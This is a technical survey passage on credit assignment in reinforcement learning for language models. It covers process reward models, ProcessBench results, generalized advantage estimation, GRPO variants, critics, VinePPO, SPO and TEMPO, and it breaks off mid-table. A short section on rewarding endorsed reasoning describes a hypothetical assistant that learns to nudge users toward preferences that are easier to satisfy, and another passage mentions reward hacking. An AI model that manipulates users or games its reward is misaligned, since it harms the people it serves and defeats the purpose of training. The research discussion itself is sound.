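Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models using PPO with a reward from a process reward model at the end of each step, and compared this with PPO using a single score from an outcome reward model. Step rewards raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 77.9% to 84.1%, while the single score raised it to 81.8%. On MATH, its accuracy rose from 28.6% to 33.0% with step rewards and to 31.3% with the single score. For LLaMA2-7B, step rewards led by 2.4 points on GSM8K and 0.8 on MATH.

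Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with either reward, and the step rewards added one or two points. Both rewards came from learned models, so the result doesn't show that a PRM beats checking the answer. After training, the PRM was worse than a majority vote at choosing among Mistral-7B's answers to MATH problems (41.1% against 42.3%). Wang and colleagues suggest that the original PRM was no longer strong enough for the improved model.

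### Rewarding reasoning that people endorse

The early case for process feedback was partly about accuracy and partly about discouraging systems from getting good results by bad means. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to maximise users' overall satisfaction, which could learn to nudge people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its merits, a later change in their preferences does not increase the reward for the action that caused it, so training does not favour the manipulation.

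Lightman and colleagues argued that process supervision should make a model's reasoning easier to understand, because it rewards the model for following "a process endorsed by humans". They also noted that safety methods often make a model less capable, an effect called an alignment tax. Step labels had improved results in their tests, so they described process supervision as having a negative alignment tax, but they left open whether this would hold outside mathematics.

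The argument works only if people, or something that reliably stands in for them, judge the steps themselves. Continuation labels instead give credit to any step that tends to be followed by a right answer, whether or not a person would approve of it, so a PRM trained on them largely scores each step by the outcome that tends to follow. Human judgement also has limits. Uesato and colleagues point out that rating the steps of a chip design takes detailed expertise, while measuring the finished chip's power consumption does not. They add that the written reasoning may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

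### How reliably do PRMs find errors?

*ProcessBench* directly tests whether a PRM can identify the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there is none. Zheng and colleagues assembled 3,400 solutions to problems from grade-school to olympiad level, and at least three experts had to agree on each case. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because the experts could not agree, so the test probably leaves out some of the hardest ones.

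The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on solutions with an error and one on solutions without. A PRM that approved everything would get 100% on the solutions without an error and 0% on those with one, so its F1 would be 0. A PRM with accuracies of 80% and 50% would get an F1 of 61.5.

| Model | Source of step labels | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' PRM | Sampled continuations | 31.5 |
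| Gadetsky and colleagues' PRM | None | 48.4 |
| Zheng and colleagues' PRM | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to find the error | – | 61.9 |
| Rahman and colleagues' PRM | Votes among 16 critiques | 67.5 |
| o1-mini, prompted to find the error | – | 87.9 |

The PRMs build on different language models, two with 7 billion parameters and two with 14 billion, so the ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. Still, the gap between continuation labels and human labels fits the known errors in continuation labels. Harder problems lower both scores by about 24 points. Wang and colleagues' PRM falls from 47.9 on GSM8K to 23.8 on Omni-MATH, and the one trained on PRM800K falls from 68.2 to 44.3.

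More recent results still favour large amounts of step annotation. In the *ProcessBench* comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision, got the best overall score, and a PRM trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels did very badly. The paper's new method beat a conventionally supervised PRM by 9.2% under the same training set-up.

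The last entry in the table, OpenAI's o1-mini, scores about 20 points higher than the best PRM listed, even though it is a general reasoning model from 2024 with no special training as a PRM. Zheng and colleagues attribute such models' advantage to the reasoning they can do before giving a verdict. That reasoning takes far more computation than a single pass through a PRM, which matters when training has to score millions of steps.

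Finding errors is also a different skill from choosing answers. Gadetsky and colleagues had ten PRMs each pick one of eight answers to problems from three mathematics benchmarks. Their average accuracies all fell between 60.0% and 60.8%, even though two of them, Wang and colleagues' PRM and the one trained on PRM800K, are 25 points apart on *ProcessBench*. A perfect selector would have reached 69.1%. To pick a good answer, a PRM only has to rank whole solutions sensibly, which it can do while often misplacing the error. Rewarding individual steps depends much more on locating errors correctly.

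## What calculation turns step rewards into advantages?

A process reward model can give one answer a dozen rewards, but the policy gradient uses a single weight for each token. The easiest method is to add up the rewards and use the total as the weight for every token, as if it were an outcome reward. This discards the order of the rewards.

A solution whose three steps earn rewards of 0.2, −0.5 and 1.0 has a total reward of 0.7 without discounting. The same rewards in reverse order also total 0.7, although that solution starts well and then gets worse.

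### Counting only the rewards still to come

The return-to-go preserves the order of the rewards. It is 0.2 − 0.5 + 1.0 = 0.7 for step 1, −0.5 + 1.0 = 0.5 for step 2, and 1.0 for step 3. For the reversed solution, the values are 0.7, −0.3 and 0.2. Using one number per episode loses no information when the only reward comes at the end, but it does lose information when rewards arrive earlier.

Giving every token the sum of the step rewards still pushes the model in the right direction on average. By the time the model writes step 3, it has already earned 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, and nothing it writes now can change that. The shared weight of 0.7 is therefore the return-to-go of 1.0 plus a constant of −0.3. This constant is a baseline, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. The same argument works for every step, so an algorithm needs value estimates only to learn from fewer episodes.

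A rough calculation shows how much the choice of weight can reduce variance. Suppose an episode has ten steps whose rewards vary independently, each with a variance of 1. If every step is weighted by the episode's total reward, each weight contains ten random rewards, so the variances of the ten weights add up to 100. With returns-to-go, which drop past rewards, they add up to 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55. With exact advantages, each weight varies only with its own step's reward, so the sum is 10. Real rewards are not independent, so dropping past rewards is not guaranteed to reduce variance. If bad starts tend to lead to good recoveries, past and future rewards partly cancel, and the total can vary less than the return-to-go.

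Weighting each step by its own reward alone is wrong even on average. A step that has a reward of −0.5 but makes a later reward of 1.0 possible would get a weight of −0.5, and training would teach the model to avoid it. *MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model for autonomous driving over several turns, does weight each turn by its own score, compared with the scores of other attempts at the same turn. This is easier to defend when a program can score each turn's output independently, as in MTDrive.

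### Two estimates of the same advantage

Suppose a trained critic or extra rollouts estimate the values before the three steps as 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The value after the last step is 0 because no more rewards can follow.

One estimate of the advantage is the return-to-go minus the value. This full-return estimate is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for step 1, 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4 for step 2 and 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6 for step 3.

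The other looks only one step ahead. It takes the step's own reward and adds the change in value:

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

For step 1 this is 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.5. For step 2 it is −0.5 + 0.4 − 0.9 = −1.0, and for step 3 it is 1.0 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The two estimates agree about step 3 but differ a lot about step 1. The critic valued the position after step 1 at 0.9, but the rest of the solution earned only 0.5. The one-step estimate uses the critic's 0.9 for step 1, so the shortfall counts only against later steps. The full-return estimate uses the 0.5 instead, so the shortfall counts against step 1 as well. The correct advantage for step 1 is 0.5 if the critic was right, but 0.1 if the position was really worth only 0.5. In the second case, the one-step estimate credits step 1 with an improvement that never happened.

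### Generalized advantage estimation

Other estimates fall in between, using the actual rewards for the next k steps and the critic's value after that. For step 1, the two-step estimate is 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.5. Each estimate is also a sum of consecutive δ terms, because the values in the middle cancel. Here, δ₁ + δ₂ = 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), the method that Schulman and colleagues analysed, averages all of them. It gives the one-step estimate a weight of 1 − λ, the two-step estimate (1 − λ)λ, the three-step estimate (1 − λ)λ², and so on, where λ is a number between 0 and 1. The term δₜ₊ₗ appears in every estimate that looks more than l steps ahead, and the weights of those estimates add up to λˡ. With no discounting, the average therefore simplifies to

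Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step estimate, and setting it to 1 gives the full-return estimate. Lambert describes 0.95 as a common default for language models. Software computes the sum backwards from the end of the episode, so it starts with step 3, which has an advantage of 0.6. Step 2 then has −1.0 + 0.95 × 0.6 = −0.43, and step 1 has 0.5 + 0.95 × (−0.43), or about 0.09.

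| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.2 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Value before the step | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Return-to-go | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| One-step advantage (λ = 0) | 0.5 | −1.0 | 0.6 |
| GAE (λ = 0.95) | 0.09 | −0.43 | 0.6 |
| Full-return advantage (λ = 1) | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.6 |

A higher λ reduces bias but adds noise. The critic's value of 0.9 is used twice. In the advantage of step 2 it is a baseline, so an error in it adds noise but no bias. In the advantage of step 1 it is a forecast of what will follow, and an error in it causes bias. Suppose the true value is 0.5, so the critic is 0.4 too high. With λ = 0, the advantage of step 1 is too high by the full 0.4. With λ = 0.95, the forecast has a weight of only 1 − λ = 0.05, so the advantage is 0.02 too high. With λ = 1, the forecast drops out, and the gradient is correct on average no matter how bad the critic is.

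A high λ brings back the noise from later rewards. In the ten-step example, with a perfect critic, the variances add up to 10 at λ = 0, about 42 at λ = 0.95 and 55 at λ = 1. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more harmful than noise, because more data reduces noise, but a biased gradient can lead to a poor solution even with unlimited samples. They also found that the best λ was much lower than the best discount factor γ, probably because a λ below 1, unlike a γ below 1, causes no bias when the critic is accurate.

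The effect of λ = 0.95 depends on the unit of time. If each token is one time step, a δ 100 tokens ahead has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. An unexpected result at the end of a long answer then affects the advantages of early tokens almost entirely through the critic, once the critic has learned to predict it. If each time step is a whole reasoning step, the same λ lets that result directly affect the advantages over most of the answer.

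### GRPO with a score for every step

GRPO has no critic, so it needs some other way to use step rewards. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, already contained a version for them. A PRM scores every step of every answer in the group. The algorithm subtracts the mean of all these scores from each one and divides by their standard deviation. The advantage of a token is then the sum of the normalised scores of its own step and all later steps. (Summing is a choice too. Some methods take the lowest remaining score instead, to make reward hacking harder.)

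Suppose the group consists of the three-step solution above and a two-step solution with rewards of 0.5 and −0.2. The five rewards have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 0.53. The normalised rewards are 0, −1.33 and 1.52 for the longer solution and 0.57 and −0.76 for the shorter one. Summing these from the last step backwards gives advantages of 0.19, 0.19 and 1.52 for the longer solution and −0.19 and −0.76 for the shorter one.

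The group calculation gives step 2 of the longer solution a positive advantage, but GAE gave it −0.43. The critic's estimate reflected that the solution was going well before step 2 and worse after it. The group calculation leaves this out, and the good third step outweighs the bad second one.

Normalising before adding has another consequence. If m is the mean score, s the standard deviation and n the number of steps left, including the current one, the advantage equals

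(return-to-go − n × m) / s

In effect, each step subtracts m, the average score, from the total. If m is positive, an extra step raises the total only when it scores above average. If m is negative, even a step that scores 0 raises the total. Because the model's choices determine how many steps follow, subtracting n × m changes what the training maximises, which a true baseline would not do.

*DeepSeekMath* reports that process supervision beat outcome supervision when the researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on two benchmarks. They attribute this to the "fine-grained, step-aware gradient coefficients". The paper shows the result only as curves and does not state the size of the gap. Learned reward models supplied the scores in both versions, so the experiment did not compare process supervision with checking the final answer. It also does not show how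 much of the gain came from the extra information in the step scores and how much from the finer division of credit, because both changed at once.

### Why a group average fits badly after the first step

Comparing answers within a group is fair at the first step, because they all start from the same prompt. At later steps, the comparison becomes less fair for several reasons.

The plainest is that returns-to-go usually shrink as an answer proceeds, since fewer rewards remain. Some methods ignore this. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PAMT*, trained a translation model whose reasoning steps earn a reward for making a reference translation more probable. They compute a return-to-go for each token but subtract the group's mean *total* return. If the steps help on average, tokens near the end get advantages that are too low in every answer, because the mean includes rewards that those tokens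 can no longer earn. (The model still outperformed other specialised translation systems on average, so the mismatch was evidently not fatal.)

*Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (Ding, Le and colleagues, 2025) pools the returns-to-go of all turns in all episodes and subtracts a single mean. If all the answers in a group are equally good and each earns 0.5 at each of three steps, every advantage should be 0. The returns-to-go are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, and the table shows the advantages that different baselines produce from them, before any division by the standard deviation.

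| What the algorithm subtracts | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean total return (Ye and colleagues) | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Mean of all returns-to-go (Ding and colleagues) | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Mean reward from each reward, before adding (*DeepSeekMath*) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean return-to-go at the same step | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The non-zero entries are mostly noise, not bias. An advantage of −1.0 for every third step pushes down the probability of whichever third step the model wrote, and these pushes cancel over many samples. But cancelling them takes extra samples, and separate advantages were meant to reduce the number of samples needed.

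Averaging rewards instead of adding them also keeps early and late steps comparable. In *Every Step Counts*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions by querying a database over several steps. They replaced each process reward with the average of that reward and the next step's new value. The three rewards in the example would become 0.225, 0.25 and 1.0. A long answer no longer has a larger value just because more steps remain, but rewards further ahead count for very little. With 4-billion-parameter models, their full method averaged 81.4 across several database benchmarks, against 78.2 for GRPO and 80.1 for the best alternative they tried. The method also introduced new rewards, so the gain is not evidence for the averaging alone.

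Comparing returns at the same step accounts for the step number but not for the state each answer has reached. In the example, step 1 took the solution to a state worth 0.9. Suppose another answer in the group made a mistake in its first step and reached a state worth only 0.3. Both then earn 0.5 from step 2 onwards, and the group's average from that point is 0.6, so the group baseline gives both second steps an advantage of −0.1. Subtracting the value of each answer's own state instead gives −0.4 for the first answer, which earned less than expected from its state, and +0.2 for the other, which earned more.

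Answers also have different numbers of steps, so the average at step 8 includes only the longer ones, which may be long because something went wrong earlier. If only one answer has an eighth step, the average is that answer's own return, so its advantage at that step is 0 whatever the return is.

The number of turns can affect the baseline even when every turn in an episode shares one advantage. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a version of GRPO that counts each episode's reward once per turn when it computes the mean. With two successes of two turns each and two failures of six turns each, the mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25 instead of 0.5. Successes then get an advantage of about +1.73 and failures about −0.58, compared with +1 and −1 in ordinary GRPO.

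The direct remedy is to compare actions taken from the same state. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, do this by sampling a new group of continuations at every turn. With K turns and groups of size G, this takes G^(K−1) rollouts, so four turns with groups of eight need 512. Every episode must also have the same number of turns. They used the method only on a two-turn task, where it needs no more rollouts than ordinary GRPO.

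### When rewards arrive and how finely credit is divided

With a critic, advantages can differ from step to step even without step rewards. Suppose the solution in the example earned only a reward of 1 at the end, with the same values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. The one-step advantages would be 0.3, −0.5 and 0.6.

Wei and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter search agents, which look up information before answering a question. They compared all four combinations of reward timing and credit division. The percentages are the shares of answers that were exactly correct, averaged over seven question sets.

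| | One shared advantage | Separate advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward only at the end** | GRPO on the final answer: 35.1% | PPO with a critic: 43.2% |
| **Reward at each turn** | GRPO on the summed rewards: 41.4% | PPO with a critic and turn rewards: 44.7% |

*DeepSeekMath*'s process-supervised GRPO and the method of Ding and colleagues also belong in the bottom right cell, although neither has a critic.

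In these runs, switching from GRPO to PPO helped more than adding turn rewards to PPO. But PPO and GRPO differ in more than how they divide credit, and GRPO training kept collapsing on this task. Wei and colleagues also copied the 41.4% from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the method, so the four figures don't come from one controlled experiment.

In their two-turn task, the agent searches Wikipedia in the first turn and answers in the second, with rewards for a successful search and for the answer. When GRPO applied the sum of these rewards to both turns, the agent answered 33.5% of the validation questions exactly right. When the search reward went only to the search turn and the answer reward to both turns, it got 50.1%. Both versions have the same total reward, so in principle they encourage the same behaviour, and the difference is consistent with the idea that assigning credit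 by turn lets the agent learn from fewer samples. That may not be the whole explanation, because the second version also normalised the two rewards separately, which changes how much each one counts. With a reward for the answer alone, the agent scored 0% and stopped making successful searches.

Ding and colleagues tested the parts of their method one at a time, on models that solve mathematics problems by writing and running code. Their baseline was ordinary GRPO, in which a single formatting error reduced the reward for the whole episode to 0. They replaced this with a penalty of 0.1 for the turn that contained the error, and average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 43.9% to 46.2%. Part of that gain may come from making the penalty milder, not from applying it only to the turn with the error. Discounting later rewards by 10% per turn then lowered the average to 45.3%. Adding partial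 rewards for wrong answers whose code resembled that of right ones raised it to 46.9%.

The paper nevertheless concludes that a discount factor of 0.9 works better than no discounting, citing scores of 46.9% and 46.2%, respectively. But the undiscounted run's figures are identical to those of the run without partial rewards, so the comparison seems to change both the discount factor and the partial rewards. The differences are also small. On the larger benchmark, with 500 problems, discounting alone lowered the score by 2.2 points, and the standard error of a single score is about 2 points.

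Credit in the table's "shared" column is less uniform than it looks. In *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, Sullivan and Koller prove that, under mild assumptions, GRPO with only an outcome reward is equivalent to training with a PRM based on sampled continuations. This can happen when answers begin with the same words. If two answers share an opening paragraph, their updates to it cancel when only one answer is right and add up when both are. The net weight on the opening therefore depends on how often its continuations succeed, much like PRM labels that come from sampling. How finely this divides the credit depends on how much the answers in a group overlap. Using the implicit step scores, Sullivan and Koller also find a flaw in GRPO's objective that can hinder learning when the steps are unevenly distributed across the group.

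## How can the value of an unfinished answer be estimated?

The three-step example assumed values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, but in real training an algorithm has to estimate such values, often from only a right-or-wrong check of the final answer. With that kind of reward, a step's advantage is how much the step changes the model's chance of finishing the solution correctly. An algorithm can train a critic to predict that chance, or have the model finish the solution several times and count the successes.

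### What a critic learns from

Researchers usually build a critic from a copy of a language model. They replace the final layer, which gives next-token probabilities, with one that outputs a single number. Training reduces the squared difference between that number and a target at every token of every answer. The simplest target is the final reward. If the language model completes a half-written solution correctly 60% of the time, the target is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, and the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 0.6.

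But the same half-written solution almost never comes up twice, so the critic has to generalise from other solutions and problems. *Segment Policy Optimization* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares each prompt to a separate environment, for which training may supply only about eight answers.

### Why critics failed on long reasoning

When ByteDance researchers applied PPO with its usual RLHF settings to competition mathematics, the model's answers quickly became shorter and its accuracy fell. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* traces this to two practices carried over from RLHF.

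One was to start the critic from a reward model. A reward model learns to score only complete answers, and it tends to give incomplete ones low scores. Early in training, the critic's predictions therefore rise simply because the answer is getting longer, and each rise counts as a positive one-step advantage. If the predictions rise by 0.001 per token, GAE with λ = 0.95 gives a token far from the end about 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 of undeserved advantage, and tokens near the end get less. The researchers blame this bias towards early tokens for the shrinking answers.

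The other habit was to use λ = 0.95 for the critic's own targets. With λ below 1, each target mixes the final reward with the critic's later predictions, and the weight of the reward falls by 5% with each token of distance from the end. At a thousand tokens, it is about 5 × 10⁻²³. So the critic learns about the start of a long answer almost entirely from its own predictions, which were initially wrong.

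The repaired algorithm, VC-PPO, pretrains the critic. The researchers froze the language model, had it write answers, and trained the critic on the actual final rewards until its predictions settled. During reinforcement learning, they kept λ = 1 for the critic's targets but used 0.95 or 0.99 for the model's advantages. With pretraining, the answers no longer collapsed, which supports the diagnosis.

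The paper also argues that using different λs adds no bias, whatever the critic predicts. That is true when the critic is used as a baseline, but not when it is used as a forecast with the model's λ below 1.

VC-PPO scored 48.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 38.9% for GRPO. Both started from the same 32-billion-parameter model and could use 16,000 tokens. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the lead is about three problems. On science questions and programming contests, where the model had little training data, the two methods were about level. In runs limited to 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 41.9% on the AIME and GRPO 35.8%. The paper's introduction reports a rise from 5.6 to 49.0, but the 5.6 comes from the 8,000-token runs.

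In those shorter runs, also setting the model's λ to 1 lowered the score to 29.4%, below GRPO's. When λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so the gain over GRPO seems to have depended on the critic's forecasts, even though they can cause bias.

### A λ that depends on length

Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, from the same company, kept both repairs and made λ depend on the number of tokens l in the answer:

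λ = 1 − 1/(αl)

They set α to 0.05, which gives a 200-token answer a λ of 0.9 and a 10,000-token answer a λ of 0.998. The GAE weights on successive one-step advantages add up to about αl, so each token's advantage has an effective horizon of roughly 5% of the answer, whatever its length. The final reward's direct weight in the first token's advantage is still only about e⁻²⁰, or 2 × 10⁻⁹, so early tokens depend on the critic as much as before.

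VAPO scored 60 on the 2024 AIME, compared with published scores of 50 for DAPO and 47 for GRPO from the same starting model. Yue and colleagues then removed VAPO's seven changes to PPO one at a time. It scored 11 without value pretraining, 33 without the separate λs, and 45 without the length-dependent λ. All three scores are below that of DAPO, which has no critic, so in this setting a badly trained critic was worse than using no critic.

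The other four changes have little to do with the critic. DAPO already had most of them, but it lacked an additional loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers. VAPO scored 54 without that loss, so the critic may account for closer to 4 points of the lead over DAPO than the full 10.

### Counting successes from fresh continuations

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates values without a critic. It cuts each sampled answer into steps and has the current model finish the solution K times from each cut. The share of correct endings is the estimated value at that cut. Every token in a step then gets the value after the step minus the value before it.

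*Math-Shepherd* used the same kind of count to label data for a PRM. VinePPO repeats the count throughout training, so its values always refer to the current model.

Returning to an earlier point in a text is easy, because it only requires feeding the model the words up to that point again. Zhang cautions that this doesn't restore the exact internal state of the original run, which can add some noise. A live website or database may be impossible to restore to an earlier state.

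Suppose K is 9, the paper's default, and 5 of the 9 continuations succeed before a step and 7 of 9 after it. The values are 0.56 and 0.78, so the step's advantage is +0.22. The standard error of each value is

√( V(1 − V) / K )

which gives about 0.17 and 0.14. The standard error of the difference is about 0.22, as large as the advantage itself. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 170 continuations at each cut.

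These noisy estimates can still train a model, because they are right on average and their errors cancel over thousands of steps. Errors also partly offset each other within an answer, because overestimating a value raises the advantage of the step before it and lowers the advantage of the step after it by the same amount. When a solution is nearly certain to succeed or fail, nearly all the continuations end the same way, so the noise almost disappears. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that most steps hardly changed the chance of success.

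### How bad was PPO's critic?

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked both kinds of estimate by running 256 continuations from each cut and treating the average, which has a standard error of at most 0.03, as the true value. They counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to 65%, while VinePPO's stayed between 70% and 90%. Nine continuations can't give an estimate within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's accuracy must therefore come largely from states that were close to certain success or failure.

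A second test is more relevant to credit assignment. The researchers sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether each method gave the highest value to the best one. For most of training, PPO's critic did little better than the 20% expected by chance. VinePPO picked the best step much more reliably.

The critic had scored well on the usual measure, explaining 70% to 90% of the variance in returns. The two findings are compatible, because a critic can explain most of the variance by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, even if it can't identify the better of two steps on the same problem. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. The researchers suspect that it had memorised common openings and could not generalise to the more varied later steps.

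VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and MATH, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. The comparison with PPO used λ = 1, which had worked best in tuning. PPO's critic was therefore only a baseline, so VinePPO's improvement over PPO should come mainly from reduced noise.

### What the continuations cost

A typical MATH solution has about eight steps. If the steps are equally long, nine continuations from each cut total 30 to 40 times the length of the answer, and VinePPO discards all of this text after counting the successes. The slowdown is much smaller, because software can generate many continuations in parallel and PPO spends time training a critic, which VinePPO doesn't have. An average training step on MATH took 380 seconds with VinePPO and 80 with PPO for the smaller model, and 583 and 312 seconds for the larger one.

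VinePPO needed fewer steps, though, and reached PPO's best accuracy 3 times as fast with the smaller model and 1.5 times as fast with the larger one. Raising K from 1 to 3 and then to 9 improved accuracy and shortened the time needed to reach a given accuracy.

These answers had at most 1,024 tokens. Longer answers have more cuts and longer continuations, so with steps of a fixed size, the extra text grows roughly with the square of the answer's length. Guo and colleagues therefore left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning tests.

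### Fewer cuts and reusable samples

One way to sample fewer continuations is to cut the answer only where its value is likely to change. If the model was nearly certain of every token in a passage, the chance of success will be about the same before and after it. The short-answer version of Segment Policy Optimization (SPO) therefore counts the tokens to which the model gave a probability below 0.9 and cuts after every fifth one. Like VinePPO, it then samples nine continuations at each cut. It also applies the advantage only to the uncertain tokens and leaves the rest out of the update.

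With a 1.1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, SPO reached 56.7% accuracy and GRPO 45.7%. SPO leaves near-certain tokens out of its update, and when Guo and colleagues did the same in GRPO, its accuracy rose to 53.6% without any intermediate values. SPO without this filter scored 55.0%. The segment values therefore added 9.3 points when neither method had the filter, and only 3.1 points when both had it.

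Cutting the answer after every second uncertain token was only slightly better than cutting after every fifth, but cutting after every hundredth was much worse.

For long reasoning, SPO organises its samples as a tree. The model writes six openings of 600 tokens, extends each in six ways by another 600 tokens, and finishes each of those in six ways, which makes 216 complete answers. The value of a segment is the average reward of all the answers that contain it, and its advantage is that value minus the average value of the six segments that start from the same point. Unlike VinePPO, SPO trains on all samples with a non-zero advantage.

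The tree also reduces how much text the model writes. If the three parts were equally long, the model would write 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 parts instead of the 648 needed for 216 separate answers. The reduction is smaller when the last part is much longer than the others, which can happen with a limit of thousands of tokens. A tree concentrates the sampling on few problems. To avoid overfitting to them, Guo and colleagues spread each tree's answers over eight rounds of training, so some answers came from a slightly outdated model.

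The table shows the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 500 MATH problems, for different limits on the length of its answers.

| Limit during the test | Before training | GRPO | SPO with a tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 tokens | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 tokens | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

SPO's large lead at short token limits nearly disappears when the limit is high enough for the model to finish. SPO mostly taught the model to reach the answer in fewer tokens. GRPO also ran without the filter for near-certain tokens, which had made a large difference on GSM8K. Training used at most 4,000 tokens, so the experiment provides little evidence about reasoning that runs to tens of thousands.

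### Values from answers the group already has

GRPO's groups contain a small tree without any special sampling, because some answers begin with the same words. Tran, Yao and Yu (2025), in *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs*, use this overlap in an algorithm called TEMPO. The value of an opening is the average reward of the answers in the group that share it. TEMPO adds the change in value at each token to GRPO's usual signal:

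A = [ (R − group mean) + V(after the token) − V(before it) ] / standard deviation

Suppose one of four answers is right and shares its opening with one wrong answer, while the other two begin differently. The value is 0.25 at the prompt, 0.5 after the shared opening, and 1 once the right answer diverges from the wrong one. GRPO gives every token in the right answer 0.75 before dividing by the standard deviation. TEMPO adds 0.25 to this at the first token and 0.5 at the token where the two answers diverge.

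Once the right answer diverges from all the others, no other answer shares its text, so its value stays at 1 until the end. The token where it diverges gets all the remaining credit, even if the decisive step comes hundreds of tokens later. TEMPO can assign credit precisely only where answers overlap, so if they diverge after a few words, it mostly rewards a choice of phrasing.

Even so, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with TEMPO scored 91.0% on MATH, compared with 87.6% for GRPO and 87.4% for PPO, in roughly the same training time. On medical exam questions, TEMPO scored 79.2%, GRPO 76.1% and PPO 72.0%. Tran and colleagues also tested a version of GRPO that updates only the tokens at which the model was uncertain. It scored 88.2% on MATH and 74.3% on the medical questions, so focusing on uncertain tokens does not by itself explain TEMPO's gain.

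### Reward models that double as critics

In RLHF, the learned model that provides the reward can also estimate the value of an unfinished answer, but ordinary reward models do this poorly. When shown only the first halves of two answers, a standard reward model with 8 billion parameters picked the one that people preferred 51% of the time, close to chance.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, trained the reward model to rank complete answers as before, but added two penalties. One is the squared difference between the model's output at each token and its final score, and the other is the squared difference between its outputs at consecutive tokens. As with a critic, the output that minimises such a penalty is the average of what follows, which is the value. Accuracy on half-answers rose to 85%, while accuracy on complete answers stayed at about 92.5%. In one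 example, a model asked for Fibonacci numbers wrote 10 instead of 8, and the score dropped sharply at that token.

This removes the initial bias that VC-PPO has to correct by pretraining. In Nikulkov's PPO runs, an ordinary critic needed 20 to 30 training steps to become accurate, while the new reward model was accurate from the start. Using one frozen model as both reward model and critic reduced peak memory by 27% and time per step by 19%, with similar reward scores. A separate comparison added a small trainable component for the values and showed no significant difference in quality from ordinary PPO, as judged by a language model.

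The estimates are approximate, particularly early in an answer. They also predict how answers in the reward model's training data would continue, not how the current language model would continue them, so the frozen version could become less accurate as training changes the language model. The frozen version still worked in these runs, but the reward model had been trained on answers of at most 1,024 tokens.

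### Are critics coming back?

Open-source developers largely gave up critics after DeepSeek-R1, but recent results have revived interest in them, according to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) proposes a critic that generates written reasoning before it outputs a value. On mathematics benchmarks, it learned from fewer samples than the alternatives and kept improving after they had levelled off. But it has to generate text for every estimate, so it loses some of the speed advantage that critics have over sampling continuations.

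Wei, Pu and colleagues suggest that earlier comparisons disagreed partly because each used a single batch size. A larger batch averages out noise but does nothing about bias. They measure how well an estimated gradient points in the true direction with a number that is 1 for a perfect match, and approximate it as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the number of answers in the batch, ν measures the noise, and c is the match that an unlimited batch would reach. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. With 128 answers the critic leads by 0.36 to 0.25. With 8,192 answers GRPO leads by 0.90 to 0.78, and the two are equal at about 2,170.

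Their experiments, more than 1,200 training runs, broadly follow this pattern. Most used small simulated control tasks, and 96 used language models. In mathematics with a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO did better than PPO with batches of 1,024 answers or more when PPO relied heavily on the critic's forecasts. When PPO relied on them only lightly, GRPO matched it from 256 answers but never did better. For agents that worked in a computer terminal for up to 64 turns, GRPO matched PPO only at 2,048, the largest batch tested. That comparison used one training run per setting. VAPO used batches of 512 for its updates, a size at which a critic is still likely to help.

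The critics in these experiments had help that an ordinary critic lacks. In mathematics, for example, they were pretrained and were given the correct answer and a worked solution, both hidden from the model. A baseline may use any information that the model's next token does not affect, so this is legitimate, but the results show only how well critics work with such help. Even then, critics were useful mostly when compute was limited, because GRPO needed less computation once it caught up.

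### The methods compared

| Source of the values | Extra cost | Bias | Noise | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
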